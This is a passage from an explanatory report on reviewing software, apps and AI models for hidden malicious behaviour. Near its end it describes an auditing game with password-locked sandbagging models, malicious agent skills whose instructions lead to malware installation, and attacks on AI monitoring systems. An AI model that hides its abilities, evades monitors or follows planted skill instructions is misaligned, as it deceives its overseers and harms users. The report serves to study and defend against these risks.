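| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

Only 9% of the packages had every sampled update fully reviewed. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that maintainers often review outsiders' contributions but not their own. The npm figure may be too low, because many npm packages contain JavaScript generated from other source code, and the method could not trace those files to a review.

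The definition of review was generous. A change counted if one account proposed it and another merged it, even if GitHub recorded no review. About 40% of the commits counted as reviewed qualified only because a second account had merged or committed them. The code that Hans Jansen contributed to xz would count as reviewed, because Jia Tan merged it. The measure also left out files that were in the published package but not in the public source, such as the altered build script in the xz attack.

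### Shared audit records

Users can avoid some of the duplicated work by recording which packages they have read. Mozilla's cargo-vet does this for Rust projects. When a developer adds or updates a dependency, the tool looks for an audit of that exact version. If there is none, the check fails until somebody reads the code and records an audit, or the project records an exception. The auditor can read the whole package or only the changes since a version that already has an audit.

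A project can also import audits from other organisations it trusts. An imported audit certifies that a named person judged a particular version, or the difference between two versions, to meet a stated standard. The tool has two built-in standards, one for software that is safe to run on a developer's own machine and a stricter one for software that is safe to deploy in a product. Even the stricter standard focuses on code that bypasses Rust's memory protections or uses powerful functions, such as those for opening files and network connections, and does not require the auditor to follow all of the package's logic.

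An imported audit therefore reflects the judgement of the auditor and of the organisation that decided who was qualified to audit. The importing project only decides to trust that organisation. If 100 companies import one two-hour audit, they save 198 hours of reading, but all of them rely on a single reader. If that reader has a 60% chance of detecting malicious code, the 100 companies together also have only a 60% chance. As in an information cascade, many companies may accept a package on one person's evidence, although here the record shows whose it is.

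A check can pass even if nobody has read all the code. When a project starts using cargo-vet, the tool can put its existing dependencies on a list of exemptions so that the check passes immediately. An auditor who reads only the differences between versions may also miss an attack spread over several releases. Still, users of a popular package can look at the audit record to see whether anybody has reviewed it, which they otherwise tend to guess.

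### Waiting before installing

Some projects wait several days before installing a new release, hoping that somebody will discover any malicious code in the meantime. The package manager pnpm and the update tool Renovate both have a setting for this. Waiting works well against attacks that people discover quickly. In October 2021, an attacker hijacked ua-parser-js, a popular JavaScript package, and published malicious versions that were available for only a few hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them.

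One objection to waiting is that it relies on others to install the release first. If every user waits a week, any problem that only shows up in use will appear a week later. Supporters reply that security companies run automated scanners on new packages soon after publication, so discovery does not depend on ordinary users. The maintainer of a hijacked package may also notice a release that they did not make.

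This reply is stronger the more attacks the scanners catch. Suppose they would expose 70 of 100 malicious releases within a week, and the other 30 would be discovered only through use. If everybody waits a week, everybody avoids the 70, but the other 30 do as much harm as if nobody had waited. If only some users wait, they also avoid any of the 30 that less cautious users expose during that week. So people who wait benefit from others' risk-taking, but they would keep much of their protection if everybody waited.

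The xz backdoor belongs with the 30. Version 5.6.0 had been public for 34 days when Freund announced his discovery, so a one-week wait would not have helped. He found the backdoor only because he was already running the new version.

Waiting also delays fixes for vulnerabilities that attackers may already be exploiting. A project can make an exception for urgent security updates, but an attacker who controls a package can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

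## Approved software that later behaves differently

Reviewers examine a program as it is on one day, but people may use it for years. During that time, its developer can release a new version, someone can tamper with the file before it reaches users, or a server can send the program new instructions. The store page usually keeps the same name, ratings and badges, so users keep relying on an approval that may no longer apply to the program they are running.

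A reviewer can tie an approval to one exact file by publishing its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so users can check that they have the file the reviewer approved. But many apps also fetch text, prices or whole screens from a server each time they open, so a user with the approved file can still see things the reviewer did not.

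### What Apple's figures count

Apple presents its more than 2 million rejections in 2025 as part of an effort to stop "bad actors" from distributing malicious software. A year earlier, in *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025), Apple called nearly 2 million blocked submissions "risky". In *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple’s App Store for Months* (2026), the blogger Heer thought it would be extraordinary if more than 20% of submissions were fraudulent, and guessed that the 2 million included every rejection. In its breakdown, Apple attributes the 2 million to breaches of its review guidelines in general, which supports the guess.

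| Apple's figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 2 million submissions rejected | Every rejection: over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates |
| Over 443,000 submissions rejected | Privacy violations, whether careless or deliberate |
| Over 371,000 submissions rejected | Spam, copies of other apps, and apps that misled users |
| Over 22,000 submissions rejected | Hidden or undocumented features, whether malicious or not |
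| Nearly 59,000 apps removed | Apps that changed after approval in order to commit financial fraud |

Even if the three specific categories of rejection don't overlap, they add up to about 836,000, so more than half of the rejections were for other reasons.

The last row comes closest to a count of malicious apps, and Apple had approved all of them. One of Apple's examples is a puzzle or calculator app that passes review and then turns into something else. Dividing the figure by the year's 9.1 million submissions would not give a failure rate, because it counts apps while the other figures count submissions, and some of the apps may have passed review before 2025. The figure also leaves out apps that changed without Apple noticing.

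### UltraMob

On 30 November 2026 the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno described spyware it had found in the App Store. Its report, *UltraMob* (2026), traces the spyware to Robco, a previously unknown Italian surveillance company. The app, MySupport, offered to map nearby cell towers and test call quality and connection speed. Once active, it could also turn on the microphone, track the phone's location, and copy contacts and photos. On some older versions of iOS, the app's last release could also read WhatsApp messages.

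*Spyware purportedly stayed undetected on the Apple App Store for six months* (Sellers, 2026) quotes 404 Media, the technology news site that published the story with the group, as reporting that the app was available from April until the end of September. *Italy Finds Spyware Behind Fake Support Texts* (Teige, 2026) cites Osservatorio Nessuno as saying the app was removed on 7 October, six days after Apple received the warning. The later date fits better with the group's analysis, which includes a version released on 30 September.

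The store's change log listed 11 versions, and Apple reviews every update, so it presumably approved the app 11 times. Osservatorio Nessuno analysed only the last four versions, all from September, so its analysis does not show whether the first version already contained the spyware. The operators had at least prepared for iPhones by then, because one of the iPhone spyware's web addresses first appeared in January.

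A reviewer who tried the app would have found a network tool that worked as promised. The surveillance started only after the user entered a code and ran a shortcut, an automated sequence of actions in Apple's Shortcuts app. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports the suspicion that the operators sent codes only to chosen targets, to avoid infecting everyone who installed the app.

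The app's requests for access would not have looked strange either, because each had a plausible purpose, as with some of the planted Android malware. The app asked for the microphone so that users could repeat numbers in an "audio test", and for contacts and photos so that it could remove duplicates. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International, who helped report the app to Apple, said there was no very clear line between the data some legitimate apps collect and what a spyware operator wants, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store*.

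The paperwork contained more clues. TechSpot's *Spyware disguised as a network utility app sat on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that the listed developer was a Sicilian construction firm and that the privacy policy named a different, apparently fake company. A reviewer could have asked why a construction firm was publishing a phone diagnostics tool, though such clues are easier to see in hindsight. The developer's privacy label listed only a device identifier, but this was not suspicious by itself, because an app that only looks for duplicate contacts on the phone does not have to declare that it collects them.

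The versions of MySupport that Osservatorio Nessuno took apart already contained the surveillance code, so a reviewer who did the same could have found it, although the app encrypted the stored address of its server. Apple told 404 Media that it had removed the app after finding hidden code designed to collect data without informing users, but nobody has established why the app passed review.

The researchers found the iPhone app while investigating websites that imitated Italian phone companies and offered Android spyware, not while checking the App Store. One related address led them to the shortcut, which contained the app's name. The investigation took more than six months, according to Torpey (2026) in *Spyware From an Italian Surveillance Firm Sat on Apple’s App Store*.

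### Apps and extensions that switch

MySupport needed the victim to enter a code, but a developer can also change an app for every user from a server. *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (Saleh, 2026) describes 19 apps, released within 12 days, that Apple had approved as harmless tools such as a shop ledger and a collection of quotes. After approval, a remote switch made them pose as Meta Ads Manager, the program companies use to run advertisements on Facebook. They opened Facebook's real login page inside the app and took over the user's session. The developers did not need to submit an update, so Apple had nothing new to review.

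On 30 November, one of these apps was the paid result above Meta's real app in a search for "ads manager", and another was the next day. Saleh says that he had reported the same scheme to Apple in July 2025, with samples and recordings, and that Apple removed those apps one at a time but closed the report as out of scope. This is one researcher's account, but anyone could have repeated the search.

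Some malicious apps delay a request until it will seem natural. Securelist (2025) describes SparkCat, a malicious component found in apps from Apple's and Google's stores. It waited until the user opened a particular screen, typically a support chat, and then asked for access to the photo library. It searched the photos for recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. A reviewer who never opened the chat would not have seen the request, and one who did might have thought it was for sending a screenshot.

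Browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser, can stay harmless for much longer. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on Clean Master, a Chrome extension with more than 200,000 installations. It had behaved properly for years and earned Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels before an update in 2024 made it malicious. The new version checked every hour for code to run in the user's browser. Browsers normally install extension updates automatically, so existing users received it without doing anything. Like a contributor's good record, the labels were a weak safeguard because they reflected past behavior.

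### How many more there are

After the UltraMob story, two bloggers disagreed about how common such apps are. Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, thinks there are many more "sleepers", because otherwise the people who find them must be lucky guessers or have examined a large part of the store. Heer had written that it would be irresponsible to speculate that the store was infested. Replying in *Is the App Store ‘Infested’ With Malicious Apps?*, Heer (2026) doubted that a typical user downloading a random app would be likely to get malware, but guessed that Tsai was right that there are many more apps like UltraMob.

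Both can be right, because if 2,000 of the two million apps in a store turned malicious after approval, a random download would still be harmless 99.9% of the time.

Tsai's argument would be stronger if the researchers had picked apps at random. Osservatorio Nessuno followed a trail from phishing websites to one app, and Saleh searched for a phrase that scammers had an obvious reason to target. Investigators with a lead can find a rare app without being lucky or examining much of the store.

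We therefore cannot calculate a rate from known cases. If a store contains N malicious apps and investigators discover each with probability d, they will find N × d on average. Ten discoveries could mean 20 malicious apps with a 50% chance of discovery each, or 10,000 with a 0.1% chance each. Apple knows only about the malicious apps it has found, and nobody outside the company can tell these situations apart because, as Heer points out, outsiders depend on press reports and on what Apple discloses.

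Auditing a random sample would help estimate how many malicious apps a store contains. If auditors thoroughly examined 3,000 randomly chosen apps and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one app in 1,000 was malicious. A store of two million apps could still contain about 2,000 malicious ones. If the auditors detected only 60% of malicious apps, that limit would rise to about 3,300. Such an audit would be expensive. In the DARPA tests, the control team spent hours on each app and still made many mistakes.

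### Reviewing the same app again

Reviewing every update gives an app store several chances to catch the same malicious function. But if every reviewer tests the app without the activation code, they can all miss the function for the same reason, and a fourth review may find nothing that the first didn't.

Repeat review also does nothing about an app that changes without an update. A store could retest approved apps at unannounced times, on ordinary phones and connections, so that the developer's server could not easily tell a reviewer from a customer. This might expose apps like the ones Saleh found, which changed for ordinary users, but it would be less useful against spyware that stays inactive until a chosen victim receives a code.

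### Comparing the program with its source

When the source code is public, users can at least check that the finished program came from it. But building the same source twice often produces slightly different files, which makes this check harder. Build tools may record the time or a folder name, for example. A project with reproducible builds removes these differences, so anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If several people build the program independently and one result differs, somebody may have tampered with that copy or with the computer that made it.

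Matching files do not show that the source is harmless, because everyone who builds a backdoored source gets the same backdoor. Builders also have to start from the right source. The altered script in the xz attack was in the release archive, so independent builders who all used that archive could have produced identical malicious files. The method only helps if somebody rebuilds the program and compares the results, which users of an ordinary App Store app can't do because they don't have its source code.

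Reproducible builds also can't rule out a backdoor shared by everyone's build tools. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that added a backdoor to the login program. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it also added the instructions for making both changes to that copy. The compiler's source code could then be clean, so a reviewer who read all of it would find nothing.

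Diverse double-compiling, the subject of Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, can expose such a compiler. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code, and T is a different compiler. The check has three steps:

1. Compile S with T. The result, A1, is a new copy of the suspect compiler.
2. Compile S again with A1 to get A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

A1 and A will normally be different files, because different compilers produced them. But if A has no hidden additions, both implement S, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same source. If A originally compiled itself from S, A2 should therefore be identical to A. A hidden addition in A would normally make the two differ.

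T can have flaws, but it must not contain tampering that would affect S in the same way. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, which is harder if unconnected people wrote them. The compilers must also produce the same output every time, or harmless differences will look like tampering. Wheeler applied the method successfully to GCC, a widely used compiler. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source.

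### Flagging new behaviour between versions

Another approach is to run the old and new versions of a program and look for suspicious differences in what they do. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, built Lily, a tool that does this for open-source software. Lily uses fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. For each kept input, Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.

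Lily raises an alarm only if the new version responds to an input with a combination of requests that it never makes on the inputs saved from earlier fuzzing, and the old version does not make that combination on the same input. The second condition alone would be a poor test, because updates are supposed to change what a program does. When Kokkonis and colleagues used only that condition, 58% of runs on harmless releases raised an alarm.

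Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, including file servers, image libraries and the programming language PHP. Three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks, and researchers had made the other ten for a benchmark. Kokkonis and colleagues planted each backdoor in one commit and in several releases of its program. They also tested 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless release updates, and ran Lily 20 times on every change, for ten minutes each time.

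| What Lily examined | Malicious changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single commits | 233 of 260 runs (90%) | 17 of 8,640 runs (0.2%) |
| Whole releases | 828 of 1,000 runs (83%) | 43 of 1,000 runs (4.3%) |

Lily detected every malicious change in at least one of its 20 runs, but a project that ran it once could easily miss some. It caught the backdoor from a real attack on ProFTPD, a file server, in 14 of 20 runs on a commit and 34 of 80 runs on releases. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have prevented this attack and the two others, though for ProFTPD that would have depended partly on luck.

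Running the tool again should help when a miss is due to chance. It detected the ProFTPD commit in 14 of 20 runs, and at that rate at least one of two independent runs would catch it 91% of the time. Repetition does not remove the false alarms, because 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases came from two updates to one sound library, and Lily flagged both updates in every run.

If one commit in 10,000 were malicious, Lily would still raise about 22 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. But checking them would take much less time than reading whole releases. In the release tests, Lily's reports averaged between 1 and 12 lines of code per program, while the updates changed between about 1,600 and more than 2 million lines.

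The 90% detection rate applies to backdoors that fuzzing can trigger. In a separate test on 337 commits, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed code on average, and Lily cannot flag code that never runs. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute most of this shortfall to immature test programs, and found that newer test programs usually reached nearly all of the changed code. The xz backdoor was not in the test set, and it used a cryptographic check that random inputs would be extremely unlikely to pass. Kokkonis and colleagues respond that developers look at reports of code that fuzzing fails to reach, so deliberately making code unreachable could draw attention to it.

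An attacker might also try to make the backdoor look normal by getting suitable inputs into the saved set beforehand. When the researchers added 100 such inputs for each backdoor, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards saved inputs that make the old and new versions behave differently, brought detection back to 90% and 84%, but raised false alarms to 2.5% of runs on harmless commits and 18% on harmless releases. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using the stricter mode on a random selection of changes, so that an attacker cannot know which changes will get it.

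## Reviewing AI models for hidden behaviour

Lily can search a program for backdoors because its code determines what it does. An AI model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which are billions of numbers that a reviewer cannot read as instructions. Reviewing a model therefore means checking both whether its files run harmful code when loaded and whether the model behaves harmfully under some condition, such as a particular phrase in a request.

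Finding out whether a model's files contain malicious code does not help a reviewer determine whether its weights encode hidden behaviour, or vice versa. Checking the files is much like ordinary malware review, and users can avoid part of the problem by choosing a safer file format, but nobody has a comparable solution for the weights.

### Files that run code

Many AI models still use pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Pickle is Python's general format for saving data, and each file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call functions, which lets programmers save almost anything but also lets an attacker write a file that starts another program.

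Other formats hold only numbers. A safetensors file, for example, begins with a list of the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. The loading program copies them into memory without following any instructions from the file, so an attacker can't use the file to run code unless the loading program has a bug. However, a model's page may also offer ordinary scripts for setting up the model, and a safe weights file doesn't protect a user who runs one of them.

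Scanning pickle files is less reliable than avoiding them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe because both files were damaged and it failed to analyse them properly. Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file one at a time, so it would have run the harmful ones before it reached the damage and reported an error. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a trial than a working attack, but the files show that a scanner can miss malicious code because it handles a file differently from the user's computer.

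### The fake Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. Somebody then published an imitation there called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to The Hacker News (2026), the imitation copied the original's entire description word for word and delivered Windows users an information stealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data. Fadilpašić reported in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the imitation briefly topped the hub's rankings. Hugging Face later disabled it.

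A user who read the description carefully would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had written it. The publisher's name, "Open-OSS", was a better clue, but it sounds plausible for OpenAI releasing open-source software. The imitation also looked popular. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer, the AI security company that identified the repository as malicious on 7 May, saw more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and believed that both numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated".

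That would be more than 13,500 downloads an hour, so the figure is not a reasonable estimate of the number of victims. A download counter records requests for a file, and an attacker can script any number of requests. Likes require accounts, but an attacker can create those too. If the hub then ranks the model higher, real users will find it and add real downloads.

Even an accurate download count would be weak evidence that a model is safe. People download a model before they know what it does, and most never examine the files. Those who see thousands of downloads may assume that somebody has checked the model. Their own downloads then raise the count without adding evidence of safety, as in an information cascade. Approvals in a code review at least come from people whose job was to examine the code, whereas a model could be downloaded 244,000 times without anyone examining it.

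### Add-ons for AI agents

Similar problems affect add-ons for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer. ClawHub is a public registry of "skills" for the open-source agent OpenClaw. A skill consists mostly of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts attached. In February 2026 Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined, about one in eight, were malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign.

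Many of these skills looked professional but told the user to first install another program, which was the malware. A scanner that looked only for harmful code in the skill itself could miss it. Reviewers have to work out what would happen if a person or an agent followed the skill's instructions. This is harder than recognising a dangerous function, but the instructions are in ordinary language, so anyone can read them.

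The rate of one in eight does not apply to other registries. Almost anyone could publish on ClawHub at the time, and one group was responsible for nearly all the malicious skills. Without that group's skills, Koi Security would have counted six malicious skills, or about one in 420 of those remaining.

### Why testing is not enough

A model's weights contain no instructions that a reviewer can read. A reviewer can test the model, but a hidden behaviour may appear only in response to an input the reviewer has no reason to try. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains three particular words in a particular order, and the attacker chose each word from a list of 10,000. There are a trillion possible sequences (10,000³), so a reviewer who tries a billion of them at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the right one.

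Additional reviewers would hardly help. If ten of them each tried a billion combinations independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be only about 1%. Under the formula for independent reviewers, adding more of them greatly improves detection when each has a 60% chance of success, but not when each has almost none.

Reviewers can look for indirect signs instead. They can search the model's answers for odd patterns, examine its internal activity, or train it further and see how it changes. Auditing games test such methods. One team gives a model a hidden property, and another team, which does not know what was done, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025, and it inspired a harder one later that year.

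### A game with models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether reviewers could identify models that hide what they can do, a behaviour known as sandbagging. AI companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs. If a model performs badly on purpose, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

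A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Some performed worse than they could on at least one test unless the request contained a secret password. Each of these had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, so the organisers could check that the ability was still there. The other models were harmless and had to perform about as well as the original models they were based on. The red team could give any model strange but harmless habits to mislead the reviewers. In earlier blinded games, red teams could not design harmless models to provoke false alarms.

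The reviewers, a "blue team" of similar size, did not know which models were harmless or how the red team had trained them. They first played a trial game in which the red team made only a token effort. The final game had two phases, both using the same five harder models.

| Stage | Methods available to the reviewers | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | Reading answers, trying different prompts | 40 person-hours | Mostly successful, but missed one of two sandbagging models |
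| Final game, phase one | The same, plus examining internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final game, phase two | Further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In phase one, the reviewers caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, so they classified one of the five correctly. Declaring every model harmless would have classified three correctly. This result does not prove that the reviewers were worse than guessing, however, because someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

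Phase one allowed 32 person-hours per model, more than three times what DARPA's control team spent on each Android app in its slower batch. Taylor and colleagues blame the result mainly on the reviewers' reliance on the models' answers, where the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. The contrast with the trial game resembles the difference between ordinary bugs and malicious code, because the methods mostly worked in the trial but failed when someone tried hard to defeat them.

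#### Access and effort

The reviewers also used probes, which are simple statistical tools for detecting a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues found that probes designed to recognise deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to the harmless habits, and the reviewers had trouble interpreting the scores or confirming that the probes worked. As a result, the team could not distinguish some good evidence from a false alarm.

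The most useful method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question. This brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, including the one the reviewers had missed in phase one. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, perhaps because the example showed them what kind of answer was expected, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

In phase two, the reviewers found the missing model with half the hours once they could train the models, which suggests that more access can help more than more time. But the same people had already spent up to 160 person-hours on these models, and they may have learned something useful even though nobody had told them how they had done. To separate the effects of access and effort, the organisers would have needed different teams with different permissions and equal time.

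More access did not stop the false alarms either. Two of the five models were sandbagging, so a team that flagged all five would have scored two out of five, the same score the reviewers got in phase two.

#### Removing a behaviour without detecting it

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. A developer can train every model on a few correct answers before measuring its abilities, without deciding which models are suspicious. This avoids the problem of false alarms, because slightly improving a model that was not sandbagging does no harm.

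This method works less well for other hidden behaviour. Training the models on examples from tests where they were not sandbagging did not bring out the abilities they hid on other tests. The developer must therefore know which ability might be hidden and have a correct answer to show the model, and a reviewer worried about an unknown backdoor has neither. The models in the game may also have been unusually easy to correct, because the red team had tied their poor performance to a password. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might be harder to change.

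The game is still closer to the problem of malicious content than most of the evidence about accidental bugs, since the red team deliberately trained the behaviour into the models, as a dishonest developer might. But it cannot provide a detection rate, because it involved only one blue team and ten models, counting those in the trial, and all the tests had clear right answers. After the game, the two teams worked together on further methods, some of which looked promising. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so it is uncertain whether the blue team would have won the game with those methods.

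### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The blue team had no information about how its models had been trained. A model's developer has the training data, earlier versions and records of the model's behaviour during development, which could reveal where a strange behaviour came from. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators see some of this material from inside the company.

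Outsiders previously tended to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses several risks. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and the risk during that time depends partly on how well the company monitors it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, as an app might hide a function during review. Apollo Research gave the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which arose from a much earlier stage of development than a final test would cover.

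Even when evaluators got more information, the company often chose how to present it. When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risks in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR said where this evidence had influenced its conclusions, but readers could not check the evidence themselves. For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies also let METR test their most capable internal models itself, but METR still needed their approval before disclosing any non-public information.

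#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants outsiders to examine the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

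*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes more of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto a report, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was removed.

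METR published two assessments three weeks later that show what this access can add and how little of it the public may see. They examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than backdoors, but the same difficulties would arise with a hidden behaviour. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and a large amount of other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

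The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR might be able to publish more under the narrower terms.

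Readers of the assessment can therefore see that METR reached its own conclusion, but they cannot check most of the reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts with the same access might have read it differently.

#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the controls people place on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and other unwanted behaviour. Goodfire studies the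 internal workings of models.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. METR sets its own priorities within the selected training run. It can test versions of the model from different stages and read the monitoring records, so it may find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire reports primarily to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI assessors whose terms are best known.

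| Evaluator | What its staff may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams | Redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Redactions of confidential information; special rules for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of past runs | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

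Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and run some of their own tests.

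OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx argued that talking to employees helps outsiders discover what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

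#### What evaluators still take on trust

How much these evaluators depend on the developer varies with the kind of evidence. If METR runs its own experiment on a model, it does not need OpenAI's opinion of the result, but it still needs OpenAI to supply the right model and complete records. An evaluator who can explore the company's systems freely has some chance of noticing that something is missing, but one who receives only a selection of material has much less.

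Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests the company refused and how this affected its conclusions. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These include some of the models that Apollo Research considers most important to examine.

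The rules about employees matter most if somebody inside the company has tampered with a model. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who suspects a colleague or manager may not want the company to know about the conversation. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can independently establish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

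Evaluators can also depend on a developer for money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges there that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A consulting company with a programme of that size has more to lose from reporting an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit that takes no money from the developer.

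Outsiders can still find problems that insiders have missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found weaknesses in the monitoring rather than hidden behaviour in a model, and nobody knows how many more they missed.

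The four assessors at OpenAI cover subjects that overlap only partly, unlike four reviewers of one model. A problem in Goodfire's area may therefore get no second outside opinion.

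## Automated reviewers as members of the group

AI models also take part in reviews. On many software projects, a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) comments on a proposed change before a person opens it. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers mainly use AI in review to understand changes, write comments and decide what to look at first. In the paper's survey, 46% of developers often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower.

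When a model comments first, people may defer to it as they would to the first reviewer in an information cascade. The model may also defer to others, because review tools often give it the author's name, a description of the change and the results of other checks.

### People who start from an automated review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an automated review affects what people find. The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. They started another third from a review by GPT-4, then a leading model, and could keep, change or delete its comments. They started the rest from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI output.

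| Starting point | Problems in final review (mean) | Planted problems found | Different lines commented on, all reviews | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% (median) | 484 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% (median) | 371 | 56 minutes |
| Complete list | 9.6 | Usually 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

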